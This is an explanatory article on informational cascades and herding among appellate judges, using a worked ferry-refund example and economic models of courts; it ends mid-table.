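# Informational cascades and herding among judges and AI evaluators

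## What is an informational cascade, and why would a careful judge join one?

An informational cascade occurs when people decide one after another, each able to see the earlier choices, and it becomes sensible to follow those choices regardless of one's own evidence. Decisions made after that point add no new information. Economists developed the idea in two 1992 papers, and others have since applied it to stock markets, medical fashions, primary elections and law. Courts are a natural case because judges often decide the same question in turn, publish their rulings and take one another's rulings seriously. The idea is also relevant to AI evaluators, which are AI models used to grade, compare or approve work, because they may see earlier evaluators' verdicts.

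Herding is the broader term for any convergence on earlier decisions that happens because of those decisions. A cascade is the extreme form, in which each new decider's private evidence has no effect on what they decide.

### Courts that may disagree

A precedent is an earlier ruling on the same legal question. It is binding if a court has a legal duty to follow it, and persuasive if the court may follow or reject it. The United States has thirteen federal courts of appeals, called circuits. A Supreme Court ruling binds all of them, and a circuit's own ruling binds the trial courts beneath it and, as a rule, its own later panels of judges. But one circuit's rulings do not bind another. A question that five circuits have already answered is still a case of first impression (one that the court has not decided before) when it reaches a sixth, and the five earlier rulings are only persuasive.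 Conflicting answers from different circuits are called a circuit split.

Suppose Congress requires ferry companies to refund the fare whenever a sailing is "cancelled", but doesn't define the word. A boat departs eleven hours late. Does the company owe a refund? A passenger sues in one circuit, and over the following years other passengers sue in others. To keep the arithmetic short, one judge decides for each circuit here, though real panels usually have three. The judges, in the order they rule, are Abbott, Brandt, Castillo and Dunn.

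Each judge reads the briefs, hears argument and studies the statute. What she learns this way, and others cannot see directly, is her private signal. It points to "refund" or "no refund", and its accuracy, p, is the probability that it points to the right answer. Public belief is how likely an answer seems to someone who knows only the public rulings. These definitions assume that the question has a right answer, which is contestable in hard cases. A reader who doubts this can take "right" to mean the answer judges would reach with unlimited time and argument.

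### The two papers of 1992

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) opens with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Common opinion gives A a 51 percent chance of being better. A hundred diners arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner with the one tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers her tip from her choice. It cancels out his own tip for B, so he follows common opinion and also goes to A. He would have gone to A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was, as is everyone after her. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

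In Banerjee's formal model, people choose in turn from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right. Each person gets a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. Once two people have chosen the same option, everyone after them chooses it too, unless their own tip matches another option someone has already chosen. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is (1−α)(1−β)/(1−α(1−β)), or about 18 percent if half the people have tips and 70 percent of tips are right. If people couldn't see one another's choices, someone in a large enough population would almost certainly find it. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality, because the person who joins the crowd does the best she can for herself but keeps those who choose after her from learning what she knew. He also shows that a large population can do better, on average,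 if the first few people to choose cannot see each other's choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) arrived at the mechanism independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and gave it its current name. One of their first examples is a referee who hears that another journal has already rejected a paper. Since he cannot measure the paper's quality perfectly himself, he should lean towards rejection, and lean further if he hears of two rejections. In their basic model, each person in a queue sees a private signal and all the earlier choices, then adopts or rejects something that is equally likely to be worth having or worthless. They define a cascade as the state in which a person's action does not depend on her private signal. They prove that when signals can take only a limited number of values, and under mild further conditions,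 the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as the queue grows.

### Three judges and a late ferry

This example uses the two-answer model with even prior odds, so "refund" has a 50 percent chance of being right before any court rules. Every judge's signal has accuracy p = 0.7. When the evidence balances exactly, a judge follows her own signal. This tie-breaking rule, which Banerjee also assumes, matters more than it seems to.

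Judge Abbott has no precedent to consult. Her signal points to "refund", which makes that answer 70 percent likely, so she rules for a refund. Anyone who reads the ruling can infer her signal.

Judge Brandt starts from a public belief of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3 in favour of a refund. A signal for "refund" multiplies those odds by 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, or 84.5 percent. A signal for "no refund" multiplies them by 3 to 7, which makes them even, and she then follows her own signal. She follows her signal in both cases, so her ruling reveals it too. Suppose she also finds for the passenger.

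Judge Castillo takes up the question next. Two independent readings agree on "refund", so public belief in that answer is 84.5 percent, or odds of 49 to 9. She studies the case, and her own signal favors the opposite answer. Multiplying 49 to 9 by 3 to 7 gives 147 to 63, or 7 to 3, so the precedent is still 70 percent likely to be right. Her reading cancels one of the two earlier ones and leaves the other, so she follows the precedent.

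She can follow the precedent without being lazy or timid. She has read the case as closely as Abbott and Brandt did, and she wants to decide it correctly. A ruling with the precedent would be right 70 percent of the time, and a ruling against it 30 percent. If she ruled by her own reading, she would more often than not do the passenger an injustice.

The problem starts with Judge Dunn, who sees three rulings for a refund but learns nothing from the third, because she knows Castillo would have ruled that way with either signal. Public belief therefore stays at 84.5 percent, and Dunn and every judge after her are in the same position as Castillo.

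If Abbott and Brandt disagree, there is a circuit split, the two signals cancel, and Castillo decides as if no one had ruled. In general, only the lead matters, meaning the number of rulings for one answer minus the number for the other. Judges follow their own signals until the lead reaches two. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), which uses the same tie rule, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) both treat the lead as a random walk that stops at plus or minus two.

 

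A cascade usually starts quickly. As *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) sets out, if each court alone is right with probability p, two courts in a row are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1−p)². With p = 0.7, those probabilities are 49 and 9 percent, so there is a 58 percent chance that a cascade has begun after two rulings. The chance rises to 82 percent after four rulings and nearly 99 percent after ten.

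### How often the line settles on the wrong answer

Consider the rulings in pairs. A pair settles the matter correctly with probability p², settles it wrongly with probability (1−p)², and splits with probability 2p(1−p), after which the next pair faces the same odds. If W is the chance that the courts end up on the wrong answer, then W = (1−p)² + 2p(1−p)W, and solving for W gives

W = (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²).

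For p = 0.7, the courts settle wrongly in 0.09/0.58, or 15.5 percent, of cases. This equals 100 percent minus the public belief of 84.5 percent, because the judges' belief is correctly calibrated when they stop adding to it. The error rate depends heavily on how hard the question is. The courts settle wrongly in 31 percent of cases when signals are right 60 percent of the time, and in little more than 1 percent when signals are right 90 percent of the time.

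The figure also depends on the tie rule. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues let a person who is exactly undecided toss a coin. If Brandt's signal went against Abbott's ruling, she would then follow Abbott half the time, so her agreement would be weaker evidence. Two matching rulings would raise public belief only to 75.3 percent. Castillo would still follow them against her own signal, with 56.7 percent confidence, and the courts would end up wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Later judges therefore do better if Brandt leans slightly toward her own signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, works out the case where only the second person in the queue slightly overrates her own signal and so never tosses the coin. With p = 0.7, its formula gives an 80.6 percent long-run chance of a correct outcome.

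### What independent judges would have achieved

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if voters' errors are independent and each voter is more likely than not to be right, adding voters makes a majority more reliable, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The table compares such a majority with the latest court in a line of courts that watch each other, with p = 0.7 in both columns.

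| Number of judges | Majority of independent judges is right | Latest judge in the sequence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 84.4% |

The columns agree at three courts because Castillo, in effect, takes a majority vote among Abbott's signal, Brandt's and her own. After that, the right-hand column rises only because some lines of cases that were still split get settled, and it can never pass 84.5 percent, however many courts join. If thirteen circuits ruled without seeing each other's decisions and then took a majority vote, the result would be wrong about 6 percent of the time, compared with nearly 16 percent when each court sees the earlier rulings.

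The cascade is right 84.5 percent of the time, even though on average fewer than four rulings carry any information before it begins. Five independent judges do slightly worse. In this model, every later judge still reads the case and forms a view, but no one else learns what it is. The cascade could be called a reasonable trade-off if reading a case took a lot of work and the later judges skipped it.

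### Ten rulings that weigh as much as two

A lawyer who finds ten circuits unanimous will be inclined to treat the question as closed. If the ten had ruled independently, she would be right, because the odds in favour of their answer would be 7 to 3 raised to the tenth power, or more than 4,700 to 1. In a cascade the odds are 49 to 9, the same as after the second ruling. A ruling is evidence only to the extent that the judge would have ruled differently had she read the statute differently. Courts three to ten would have ruled for a refund whatever their own reading, so their rulings were equally likely whether or not the statute requires refunds.

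Earlier disagreement does not change this. If the first two circuits split and the next ten all order refunds, the first two rulings cancel out and the third and fourth create a lead of two. The remaining eight add no information, although a count of eleven to one looks overwhelming.

Two features of the set-up produce the blockage: later judges see rulings and not signals, and a ruling is much coarser than the view behind it. Banerjee contrasts his result with a model in which each person announces a numerical estimate of some unknown quantity. In that model, later people can work out everything the person knows from the announcement and build on it, so the estimates converge on the truth. A court that can only order or refuse a refund cannot express its view that precisely, at least in the part of its decision that the model counts.

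The assumption that every judge's private signal is 70 percent accurate also matters. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) distinguishes herds, in which everybody eventually acts alike, from cascades, in which private signals stop affecting decisions. It shows that a herd must form even in settings where a cascade never does, and that wrong herds can arise only if there is a limit on how strong a private signal can be. Without a limit, some judge eventually sees evidence strong enough to outweigh the precedents, however many there are. This result may offer little reassurance because, as the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues points out, no data could distinguish extremely strong but extremely rare signals from signals that never occur, and learning without a limit can be slow enough to look like no learning at all.

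### Why a long line of cases can break easily

Ten rulings in a cascade provide only as much evidence as two, so one sufficiently accurate signal can outweigh them. Suppose the eleventh judge, Yates, spent twenty years in maritime law. Her signal on ferry questions is right 90 percent of the time, and the other judges know it. This time, her signal is "no refund". Multiplying the odds of 49 to 9 for the precedent by 1 to 9 gives 49 to 81, so she now thinks it 62 percent likely that the ten earlier courts were wrong, and she rules against them. Any contrary signal more than 84.5 percent accurate would have had the same effect.

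After her ruling, public belief leans mildly towards "no refund", at the same 62 percent, so the next ordinary judge will again rule on her own signal. If that signal agrees with Yates, one further ruling is enough to start a cascade in the opposite direction. If Yates had read the case as the earlier courts did, her concurrence would have been the first informative ruling since the second, and it would have raised public belief in a refund from 84.5 to 98 percent.

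The others need to know of her expertise. If they took her for an ordinary judge, they would see her ruling as a mistake, because an ordinary judge in her place should have followed the cascade. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, later people respond to unexpected departures in this way and go on believing what they would have believed had the person conformed.

An expert judge helps less when she goes first. If Abbott's signal were right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, Brandt would follow Abbott even when her own signal disagreed, and so would every later judge. Every decision would then depend on Abbott's signal alone and be right 71 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent if all the signals were equally accurate. The 2021 survey connects this with the Talmud's account of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted from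 most junior to most senior so that the junior members spoke before they could hear the senior ones' views.

New public information can have the same effect as a Judge Yates. If a historian publishes the drafting records of the ferry statute, and they point to "no refund" about as reliably as one judge's reading does, public belief falls from 84.5 to 70 percent. The next judge whose own signal opposes the precedent is then again exactly undecided and follows her own view. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when signals are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public information arrives, 0.86 if one item arrives on average over the thousand decisions, and 0.98 if ten do.

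The mere possibility that the right answer has changed can be enough to break a cascade. In an example from the 2021 survey, there is a 10 percent chance that the right answer is redrawn at random just before the 101st decision, and so a 5 percent chance that it changes. The cascade breaks because the 101st person now does best to use her own signal. The common practice then reverses with a probability of a little over 9 percent, almost twice the probability that the right answer changed.

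For these reasons, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, consider it too extreme to conclude that shared knowledge stops growing completely and permanently. They think it more plausible that it grows much more slowly than it could, with long periods of no growth. They add that visible results, such as a project's earnings, can dislodge a bad cascade. Judges have less of this help than investors, since no later event reveals whether "cancelled" covered a late boat.

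### Four things that look like a cascade

A run of matching rulings can have several causes. Hirshleifer and Teoh classify the reasons people's behaviour converges, and four that matter for courts are easy to mistake for a cascade.

Obedience to binding precedent is the clearest example. A trial judge in Abbott's circuit must order the refund even if she is certain that Abbott got it wrong. Even a signal that was 99 percent accurate would not free her to rule otherwise, whereas Castillo follows Abbott and Brandt only because she thinks they are probably right. Binding precedent also settles the law earlier. If Abbott's ruling alone bound every court in the country and no higher court ever reviewed it, the law would be right 70 percent of the time, which is less often than under the cascade.

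Concern for reputation is harder to detect. A judge may follow other circuits because a lone dissent would make her look eccentric or incompetent. Banerjee makes the same distinction between his own model, in which people benefit directly from choosing well, and one that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, in which agents copy each other because they gain by convincing someone else that they are right. If judges could rule anonymously, Castillo would still rule as she did, while a judge who cared only about appearances would go back to her own reading.

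A judge may also value a uniform national law enough to follow a precedent that she believes is probably mistaken. A ferry company that sails between two circuits, for example, has good reason to want one refund rule. When uniformity is the motive, the tenth ruling does count for more than the second, because each additional circuit that adopts a rule makes departing from it more disruptive, just as each additional driver on the right makes it more dangerous to drive on the left. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this contrast to explain why cascades are fragile. Conformity that rests on sanctions, shared benefits or a preference for conforming becomes more stable as more people join, but a cascade does not.

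The last possibility is that the question was easy. Ten courts may agree because the statute is clear and each of them read it correctly, without influencing one another. Hirshleifer and Teoh call this clustering, a parallel response to a common outside cause, and exclude it from their definition of herding. It is the only one of the four possibilities in which unanimity is as strong as it looks, but it can look the same from the outside as a cascade. If private signals are 99 percent accurate, ten courts that never read each other's opinions will all give the right answer about 90 percent of the time. If signals are 70 percent accurate, ten such courts will be unanimous less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ten courts that follow each other's rulings. We therefore can't tell from a count of rulings whether the question was easy or the courts followed one another.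 We would need to know what the judges would have thought on their own. Laboratory experimenters can arrange this by handing out the private signals themselves, but published opinions rarely disclose it.

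## How do formal models of courts produce herding?

In the ferry example, nobody tells the judges whether they were right, whereas the Supreme Court occasionally tells American appeals courts. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, added this higher court to a model of herding, and later modellers of courts have compared their results with theirs.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

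Each appeals court in the model has private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law. It also sees what other appeals courts decided in similar cases, and it combines the two by Bayes' rule, as Castillo did. The appeals court is in effect forecasting the supreme court's interpretation. Daughety and Reinganum explain why in a related model, *Appealing Judgments* (2000). An appeals court takes the facts from the trial court but has wide discretion over the law, and its one risk is that a higher court will read the law differently and reverse it.

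This definition of the task avoids the objection that hard cases have no right answer, because the right answer is whatever the Supreme Court would say if it took the case. Abbott's ruling then gives Brandt evidence of how the justices would rule, since Abbott was trying to predict that too.

Daughety and Reinganum find that later decisions rely progressively more on earlier decisions and less on the court's private information. This is a weaker result than a cascade, in which private information has no effect. The ferry judges switched abruptly from their own readings to the precedents because every reading in that example was equally strong. Real readings range from finding a statute almost clear to barely leaning toward one interpretation.

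Graded readings make the change gradual. The following example is not Daughety and Reinganum's own. Suppose each court that studies the ferry statute forms its own estimate of the probability that the Supreme Court would order a refund. The estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and are well calibrated, so a refund is right in 80 percent of the cases where the estimate is 80 percent. A court that ruled on its own reading alone would be right 75 percent of the time.

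The first court orders a refund. Observers learn only that its figure was above 50, which puts the odds that a refund is right at 3 to 1. The second court will then refuse a refund only if its own figure is below 25. If it orders one, observers learn only that its figure was above 25, and the odds rise to 5 to 1. An independent ruling would have raised them to 9 to 1. In general, if the odds stand at L to 1, the next court refuses a refund when its figure, as a fraction of 100, is below t = 1/(L+1). It orders one with probability 1 − t² if a refund is right and (1 − t)² if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is (L+2)/L, so each matching ruling adds two to L.

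| Earlier rulings, all for a refund | Public belief in a refund | The next court refuses only if its own figure is below | Public belief had the courts ruled independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 3.8% | over 99.99% |

After six refunds, the seventh court's own reading points against a refund about 29 percent of the time, but the court refuses one only 1.5 percent of the time, so nineteen in twenty contrary readings never show up in a ruling. This is not a cascade in the strict sense, because a court with a strong enough contrary reading will still refuse a refund, and Smith and Sørensen's result about signals of unlimited strength applies. But the agreement of six circuits favors a refund by only 13 to 1, whereas six independent rulings would favor it by 729 to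 1.

When a court does refuse, public belief shifts sharply. If the seventh court breaks with the other six, everyone can infer that its reading favoured "no refund" by more than 13 to 1, and public belief in a refund drops from 93 to 32.5 percent. Judge Yates could change minds only because her colleagues knew of her expertise, but with graded readings, departing from a long line of cases is itself evidence of a strong reading, provided that other judges assume the departing court reasoned properly.

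### Why a wrong consensus can last

Daughety and Reinganum add that herding on the wrong decision may go uncorrected, since higher courts rarely review decisions that agree with each other. The US Supreme Court chooses almost all of its cases, and a circuit split is one of the main reasons it takes one. It also hears few cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), the Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 Terms, while the circuits issue thousands of precedential decisions a year.

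Herding therefore prevents many of the circuit splits that might prompt the Supreme Court to correct an error. In the graded example, six circuits disagree on 82 percent of questions if they rule independently but on only 29 percent if they watch each other, so about two thirds of the splits never appear. Circuits that watch each other are unanimously wrong on about 5 percent of questions, compared with 1 in 4,000 for independent circuits. Because a wrong consensus looks the same from outside as a right one, catching even a few of these errors would require reviewing some unanimous rulings at random, and the Supreme Court doesn't choose its cases that way.

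Supreme Court review may not be enough either, because the justices themselves sometimes give weight to how many circuits agree. Bruhl, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, gives the example of *United States v. Tinklenberg*, a case about the federal Speedy Trial Act. The majority found the statute's key language ambiguous and listed six considerations that settled its meaning. One was that all but one of the courts of appeals had ruled the same way, which the majority said deserved "strong consideration".

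A model in which circuits try to forecast the Supreme Court has a problem if the justices defer to a consensus among the circuits. A herd can then make its own forecast come true, and if the first two circuits misread the statute, no reversal will reveal the error.

### Six circuits and the Coal Act

Daughety and Reinganum illustrate their model with a then-recent Supreme Court decision that found a basic provision of a law unconstitutional, although six circuits had upheld the law. Their description fits the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992 (the Coal Act), which the Court considered the year before their article appeared.

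A 1946 labour agreement between coal operators and the miners' union led to funds that paid the medical expenses of miners and their families. By the 1980s the funds were in trouble. According to the Department of Justice's petition in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.*, health costs rose while operators left the business or switched to non-union labour, and each departure left the remaining companies with more to pay, which drove more of them out. Congress responded by making companies pay for retired miners they had once employed, and the Social Security Administration decided which company owed what. One company it charged was Eastern Enterprises, which had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965.

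Eastern sued and lost in the First Circuit in 1997. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater*, Judge Selya wrote that the company's constitutional arguments were "retreads which have taken their lumps" in five other circuits. The First Circuit was the sixth to reject them, which matches Daughety and Reinganum's count. Eastern then took its case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for the company in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* on 25 June 1998.

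The case is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. It seems to fit the model because six courts in a row upheld the Act, the last of them knew about the other five, and the justices then disagreed with all six.

The justices reversed by only five to four, and the five could not agree on a reason. Four of them thought the Act took Eastern's property without compensation. Justice Kennedy rejected that argument and voted for Eastern because he thought the Act reached so far back in time that it violated due process, a ground on which no other justice's vote rested. The four dissenters thought the Act was constitutional, so five of the nine justices rejected the takings argument, as the First Circuit had. In Daughety and Reinganum's terms, the circuits made a wrong forecast. It is much harder to say that they misread the Constitution, and their forecast would have been right if one justice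 in the majority had voted the other way.

The ruling was also narrower than "a basic provision" suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, in *Sidney Coal Co., Inc. v. Massanari* (2002), summarized it as protecting companies that had left the system before 1974, when miners first had reason to expect benefits for life. Other companies still had to pay. In the Third Circuit, several of them relied on Eastern's victory, but Judge McKee held that the Act was constitutional as applied to them. Much of what the six circuits had decided therefore survived.

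A separate Department of Justice brief described a company that had made its payments, challenged the Act and lost in the lower courts. Its judgment was already final when the Supreme Court ruled for Eastern, whose situation was similar. The government then cancelled only the company's future obligations. If the earlier courts had deferred to one another against their own readings, companies like this one bore the cost.

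The six circuits may have agreed without deferring to one another, because the Supreme Court had upheld comparable laws in 1976, 1986 and 1993. Those laws charged companies for past workers' illnesses or for pension funds the companies had left. A judge unaware of the other circuits' rulings could have predicted from these three decisions that the Coal Act would survive. Hirshleifer and Teoh do not count such parallel responses to a common cause as herding. Judge Selya's remark shows that his panel knew of the other circuits' earlier rulings, but not that it would have ruled differently without them. He also rejected an administrative law argument that he called new, so his panel was willing to rule against Eastern even where it had no other circuits to follow.

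The case also drew notice, and makes a good illustration, because the Court reversed a consensus, which it seldom reviews. In the graded example, one in fourteen unanimous lines of six is wrong, so a herding model predicts occasional reversals like this one. A model in which circuits read the precedents independently and the Supreme Court sometimes changes direction predicts them too, so one reversal is not enough to choose between the models.

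### Judges who want to look able

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, courts care only about getting the law right, as the Supreme Court sees it. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) keeps the private signal and the visible precedents, but its judge wants an evaluator, such as a promotion committee, to think she is good at interpreting the law.

In Levy's model, a judge's ability is the accuracy of her private signal, which is uniformly distributed between 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and 1. Only the judge knows her ability. Earlier rulings by other courts point to one answer, and everyone knows the probability q that they are right. The judge sees her signal and rules. The losing side then learns what an appeal would cost and decides whether to bring one. If it does, the higher court finds out the truth and affirms or reverses. The evaluator sees the ruling and the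 result of any appeal, but without an appeal never learns whether the ruling was correct.

In the ferry example, q is 0.845 after Abbott and Brandt have both ordered refunds. A judge who cared only about ruling correctly would contradict these precedents when her signal opposed them and her accuracy was above 84.5 percent. If the evaluator expects every judge to behave this way, then before any appeal the evaluator would estimate an average accuracy of about 92 percent for judges who contradict the precedents and about 74 percent for those who follow them. Castillo's signal is only 70 percent accurate, so if she contradicts the precedents she will probably be wrong, but she will appear to be a highly accurate judge like Yates.

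Levy concludes that careerist judges are too "creative" in that they contradict earlier decisions more often than is efficient, and that this excess is greatest among less able judges. Appeals limit it, because a ruling against precedent is more likely to be appealed, and the evaluator learns from a reversal that the judge was mistaken. The weakest judges know they are the most likely to be found out, so they can't fully copy the strongest, and contradicting precedent remains some evidence of ability.

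This leads Levy to the unexpected conclusion that judges behave more efficiently when informed outsiders, rather than senior judges, choose whom to promote. Senior judges can work out the right answer whether or not anyone appeals, so a judge they evaluate would be proved right or wrong whatever she decided. Outsiders mostly learn the right answer from appeals, so when they do the choosing, contradicting the precedents also increases the judge's chance of being proved wrong.

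In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, concern for reputation makes managers conform. The managers don't know how able they are, and able managers tend to receive the same signals, so agreeing with a colleague makes a manager look able. Levy's judges know their own ability, and the able ones need other courts' opinions less, so disagreeing with those courts does more for a judge's reputation than agreeing. Which model fits a given court depends on whether the people who promote its judges see a lone ruling as a sign of independence or of error.

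Levy models a judge deciding a single case and measures efficiency by correct outcomes and the cost of appeals. In a line of cases, a judge who follows her own reading too often also helps later judges, because she reduces Banerjee's herd externality. Moderate careerism might therefore help a sequence of courts even where it harms the litigants in front of the judge, though Levy's model doesn't cover sequences and the size of the benefit is unknown.

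Levy's model also suggests why rulings are so coarse, which is part of what blocks learning in the ferry example. The judge in her model can announce a holding anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, but a careerist judge still uses only two of the possible decisions. If Levy is right, a finer scale won't make judges report their views more finely as long as they care mainly about looking able.

### Judges who want one law

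A judge may also want courts elsewhere to apply the same rule. In *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*, Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron model judges who have no authority over each other and want the law to be both correct and consistent. They adapt Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's 2002 framework, in which each person tries to match both an unknown truth and what everyone else does.

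Suppose the ferry question is now how many hours late a boat must be before it counts as cancelled. A prominent judge has published an opinion proposing six hours. A second judge's study of the statute suggests twelve, and the two views are equally reliable. If she cared only about correctness, she would choose the midpoint, nine. But she also wants to end up near the other judges. She can't see their private views, and they can't see hers, but all of them have read the prominent opinion and know that the others have too. That opinion is the best guide to where the others will end up, so she gives it more weight and chooses fewer than nine hours.

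In Morris and Shin's framework, a judge gives the public view a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)), where α and β are the precision (inverse variance) of the public and private views, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much the judge cares about matching the others. Suppose the prominent opinion favors six hours and a judge's private view favors twelve. If the two are equally precise, she gives the prominent opinion two thirds of the weight and chooses eight hours when r = 0.5, and gives it four fifths and chooses 7.2 when r = 0.75. Her private view still counts, so this is not a cascade. But every other judge also leans toward the prominent opinion, so if six hours is a mistake, they all share a large part of it.

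The same arithmetic shows why a prominent judge might keep quiet. Suppose there is no earlier guidance and she cares only about how close the other judges' rulings come to the truth. If she stays silent, each of them relies on his own private view. If she publishes, they gain her information but give it too much weight. When r is above 0.5, her opinion brings their rulings closer to the truth only if it is more than (2r − 1) times as precise as an ordinary judge's private view. With r = 0.75, she should stay silent unless her view is more than half as precise as theirs.

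Shadmehr and colleagues conclude that the prominent judges who care most about correct law are the most inclined to hold back. A prominent judge who cares mainly about uniformity has less reason to do so, since even a mediocre opinion gives everyone something to converge on. Judges similarly give established precedent extra weight because they know the others know it, so courts can keep an old rule even when knowledge of a better one is scattered among them. A prominent judge can move all the courts at once, but possibly in the wrong direction.

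The paper's example of a successful move is *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970). Judge Skelly Wright held that a lease is a contract like any other, so a tenant can defend against eviction by showing that the landlord failed to keep the home habitable. His ruling was not binding outside the D.C. Circuit, but state courts around the country adopted it and often cited him.

Their example of an unsuccessful one is *United States v. Garcia* (2007), in which Judge Richard Posner held for the Seventh Circuit that police tracking a car with a GPS device is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. He compared the device to surveillance cameras and satellite images. The nearest Supreme Court precedent, a 1983 case about a radio beeper hidden in a car, had left open the question of mass surveillance. Most courts agreed with Posner, but the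 D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2010, creating a split. The Supreme Court reviewed the D.C. Circuit's case as *United States v. Jones* in 2012 and held unanimously that attaching a GPS device to a car and tracking it was a search.

*Garcia* is a better candidate than the Coal Act for a consensus that went wrong, because no justice defended the result that most courts had reached. It also fits the argument about splits, since review followed a disagreement. But neither *Garcia* nor *Javins* shows why other courts followed the prominent judge. Those courts may have wanted uniformity, as Shadmehr and colleagues suggest. They may have thought that Posner and Wright were probably right, as Castillo would have done, or found their reasoning convincing.

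Shadmehr and colleagues cite Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit as an example of deliberate silence. In a 1983 bankruptcy case, he admitted that his narrow ruling withheld guidance that bankruptcy judges surely wanted, and said it was better to wait until the courts had seen more varied facts and heard from scholars. His stated worry was that he knew too little. Shadmehr and colleagues added the fear that other judges would overreact, but a judge without that fear could have written the same passage.

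### What a dissenter gives the others

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, brought cascades to a wider legal audience in *Conformity and Dissent* (2002). He argued that appeals courts may fall into cascades, particularly on technical questions where a judge has little confidence in her own view, and that lawyers should then give less weight to agreement among many circuits. He also distinguished informational cascades from reputational ones, in which people privately think the group is wrong but go along with it to keep its good opinion.

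Sunstein's main argument is that conformists benefit from what others have revealed and add nothing to it, while dissenters give everyone else information and often suffer for it. This reverses the common view that conformists are public-spirited and dissenters selfish. The judges in Levy's model are a partial exception because they gain from standing out. Their dissents are therefore less trustworthy, since a judge who benefits from looking independent will sometimes contradict a precedent she believes is right.

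## What could stop a cascade among judges?

Sunstein's dissenter informs other judges by ruling differently. A judge who rules the same way can also inform them, because appeals courts usually publish reasons along with results. The ferry model leaves out these reasons, though the legal scholar Eric Talley thought they mattered a great deal.

Talley's *Precedential Cascades* (1999) starts from an analogy between courts and markets. Prices convey information scattered among many buyers and sellers, and early law-and-economics scholars hoped precedent could do the same, so that judges deciding one dispute at a time would converge on efficient rules without anyone planning it. Critics replied that judges don't bear the consequences of bad rules and that the disputes reaching court are a skewed sample. A cascade would be a further problem, because it can mislead even conscientious judges who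 hear representative cases.

For a cascade to start, courts must take up the same question in turn and know the earlier results. They must want roughly the same thing from the law, or the earlier results will be poor guidance. No judge's own reading can be strong enough to outweigh the precedents. Later courts must also know what earlier courts decided but not how the case looked to those courts. Talley argues that the conditions for cascades among courts are highly restrictive, partly because judges can pass on detailed information in written opinions.

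### What an honest opinion would add

Suppose again that Castillo follows Abbott and Brandt in ordering a refund although her own signal points to "no refund". This time she writes in her opinion that, had the question been new, she would have read "cancelled" to exclude a late sailing. Judge Dunn can now infer Castillo's signal, which the ruling alone would not have revealed. Dunn therefore knows three signals, two for a refund and one against, so public belief in a refund is 70 percent rather than 84.5 percent. If Dunn's own signal is also "no refund", the evidence balances exactly, and she follows her signal and rules for the ferry company.

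If every opinion truthfully disclosed its author's signal, each judge could pool all the earlier signals with her own. She would be as accurate as a majority of independent judges, which is 93.8 percent at the thirteenth court and more than 98 percent at the twenty-fifth. Later signals would also correct early mistakes. Each new signal is right 70 percent of the time and wrong 30 percent, so on average a mistaken lead of two signals would shrink by 0.4 per opinion and take five more opinions to disappear.

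The litigants lose nothing by this arrangement, because Castillo informs Dunn while giving the passenger the ruling that she thinks is probably right.

### Why a real opinion tells less

Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, replies that judges write the opinion after they have chosen the result. Drawing on work by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, he points out that the result limits which opinion a judge can write, so the opinion may not perfectly reflect her private information. Castillo, for example, has to explain in her opinion why the statute requires a refund. The best arguments for that may be Abbott's, and including Castillo's own doubts would weaken the explanation.

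How much this matters depends on how many doubting judges keep quiet. Suppose that half the judges who follow precedent against their own signals say so, while the other half write opinions that look just like those of convinced judges. If a refund is right, 85 percent of opinions will show no doubt, with 70 percent coming from convinced judges and 15 percent from silent doubters. If a refund is wrong, the figure is 65 percent. An opinion that orders a refund and shows no doubt therefore multiplies the odds that a refund is right by 85/65, or about 1.3, compared with 7/3, or about 2.3, if every judge were candid. About three such opinions provide as much evidence as one would if every judge were candid. The table shows how much evidence ten refund rulings provide when none of the opinions expresses doubt.

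| Share of doubting judges who say so | Odds in favour of a refund | Public belief in a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% |
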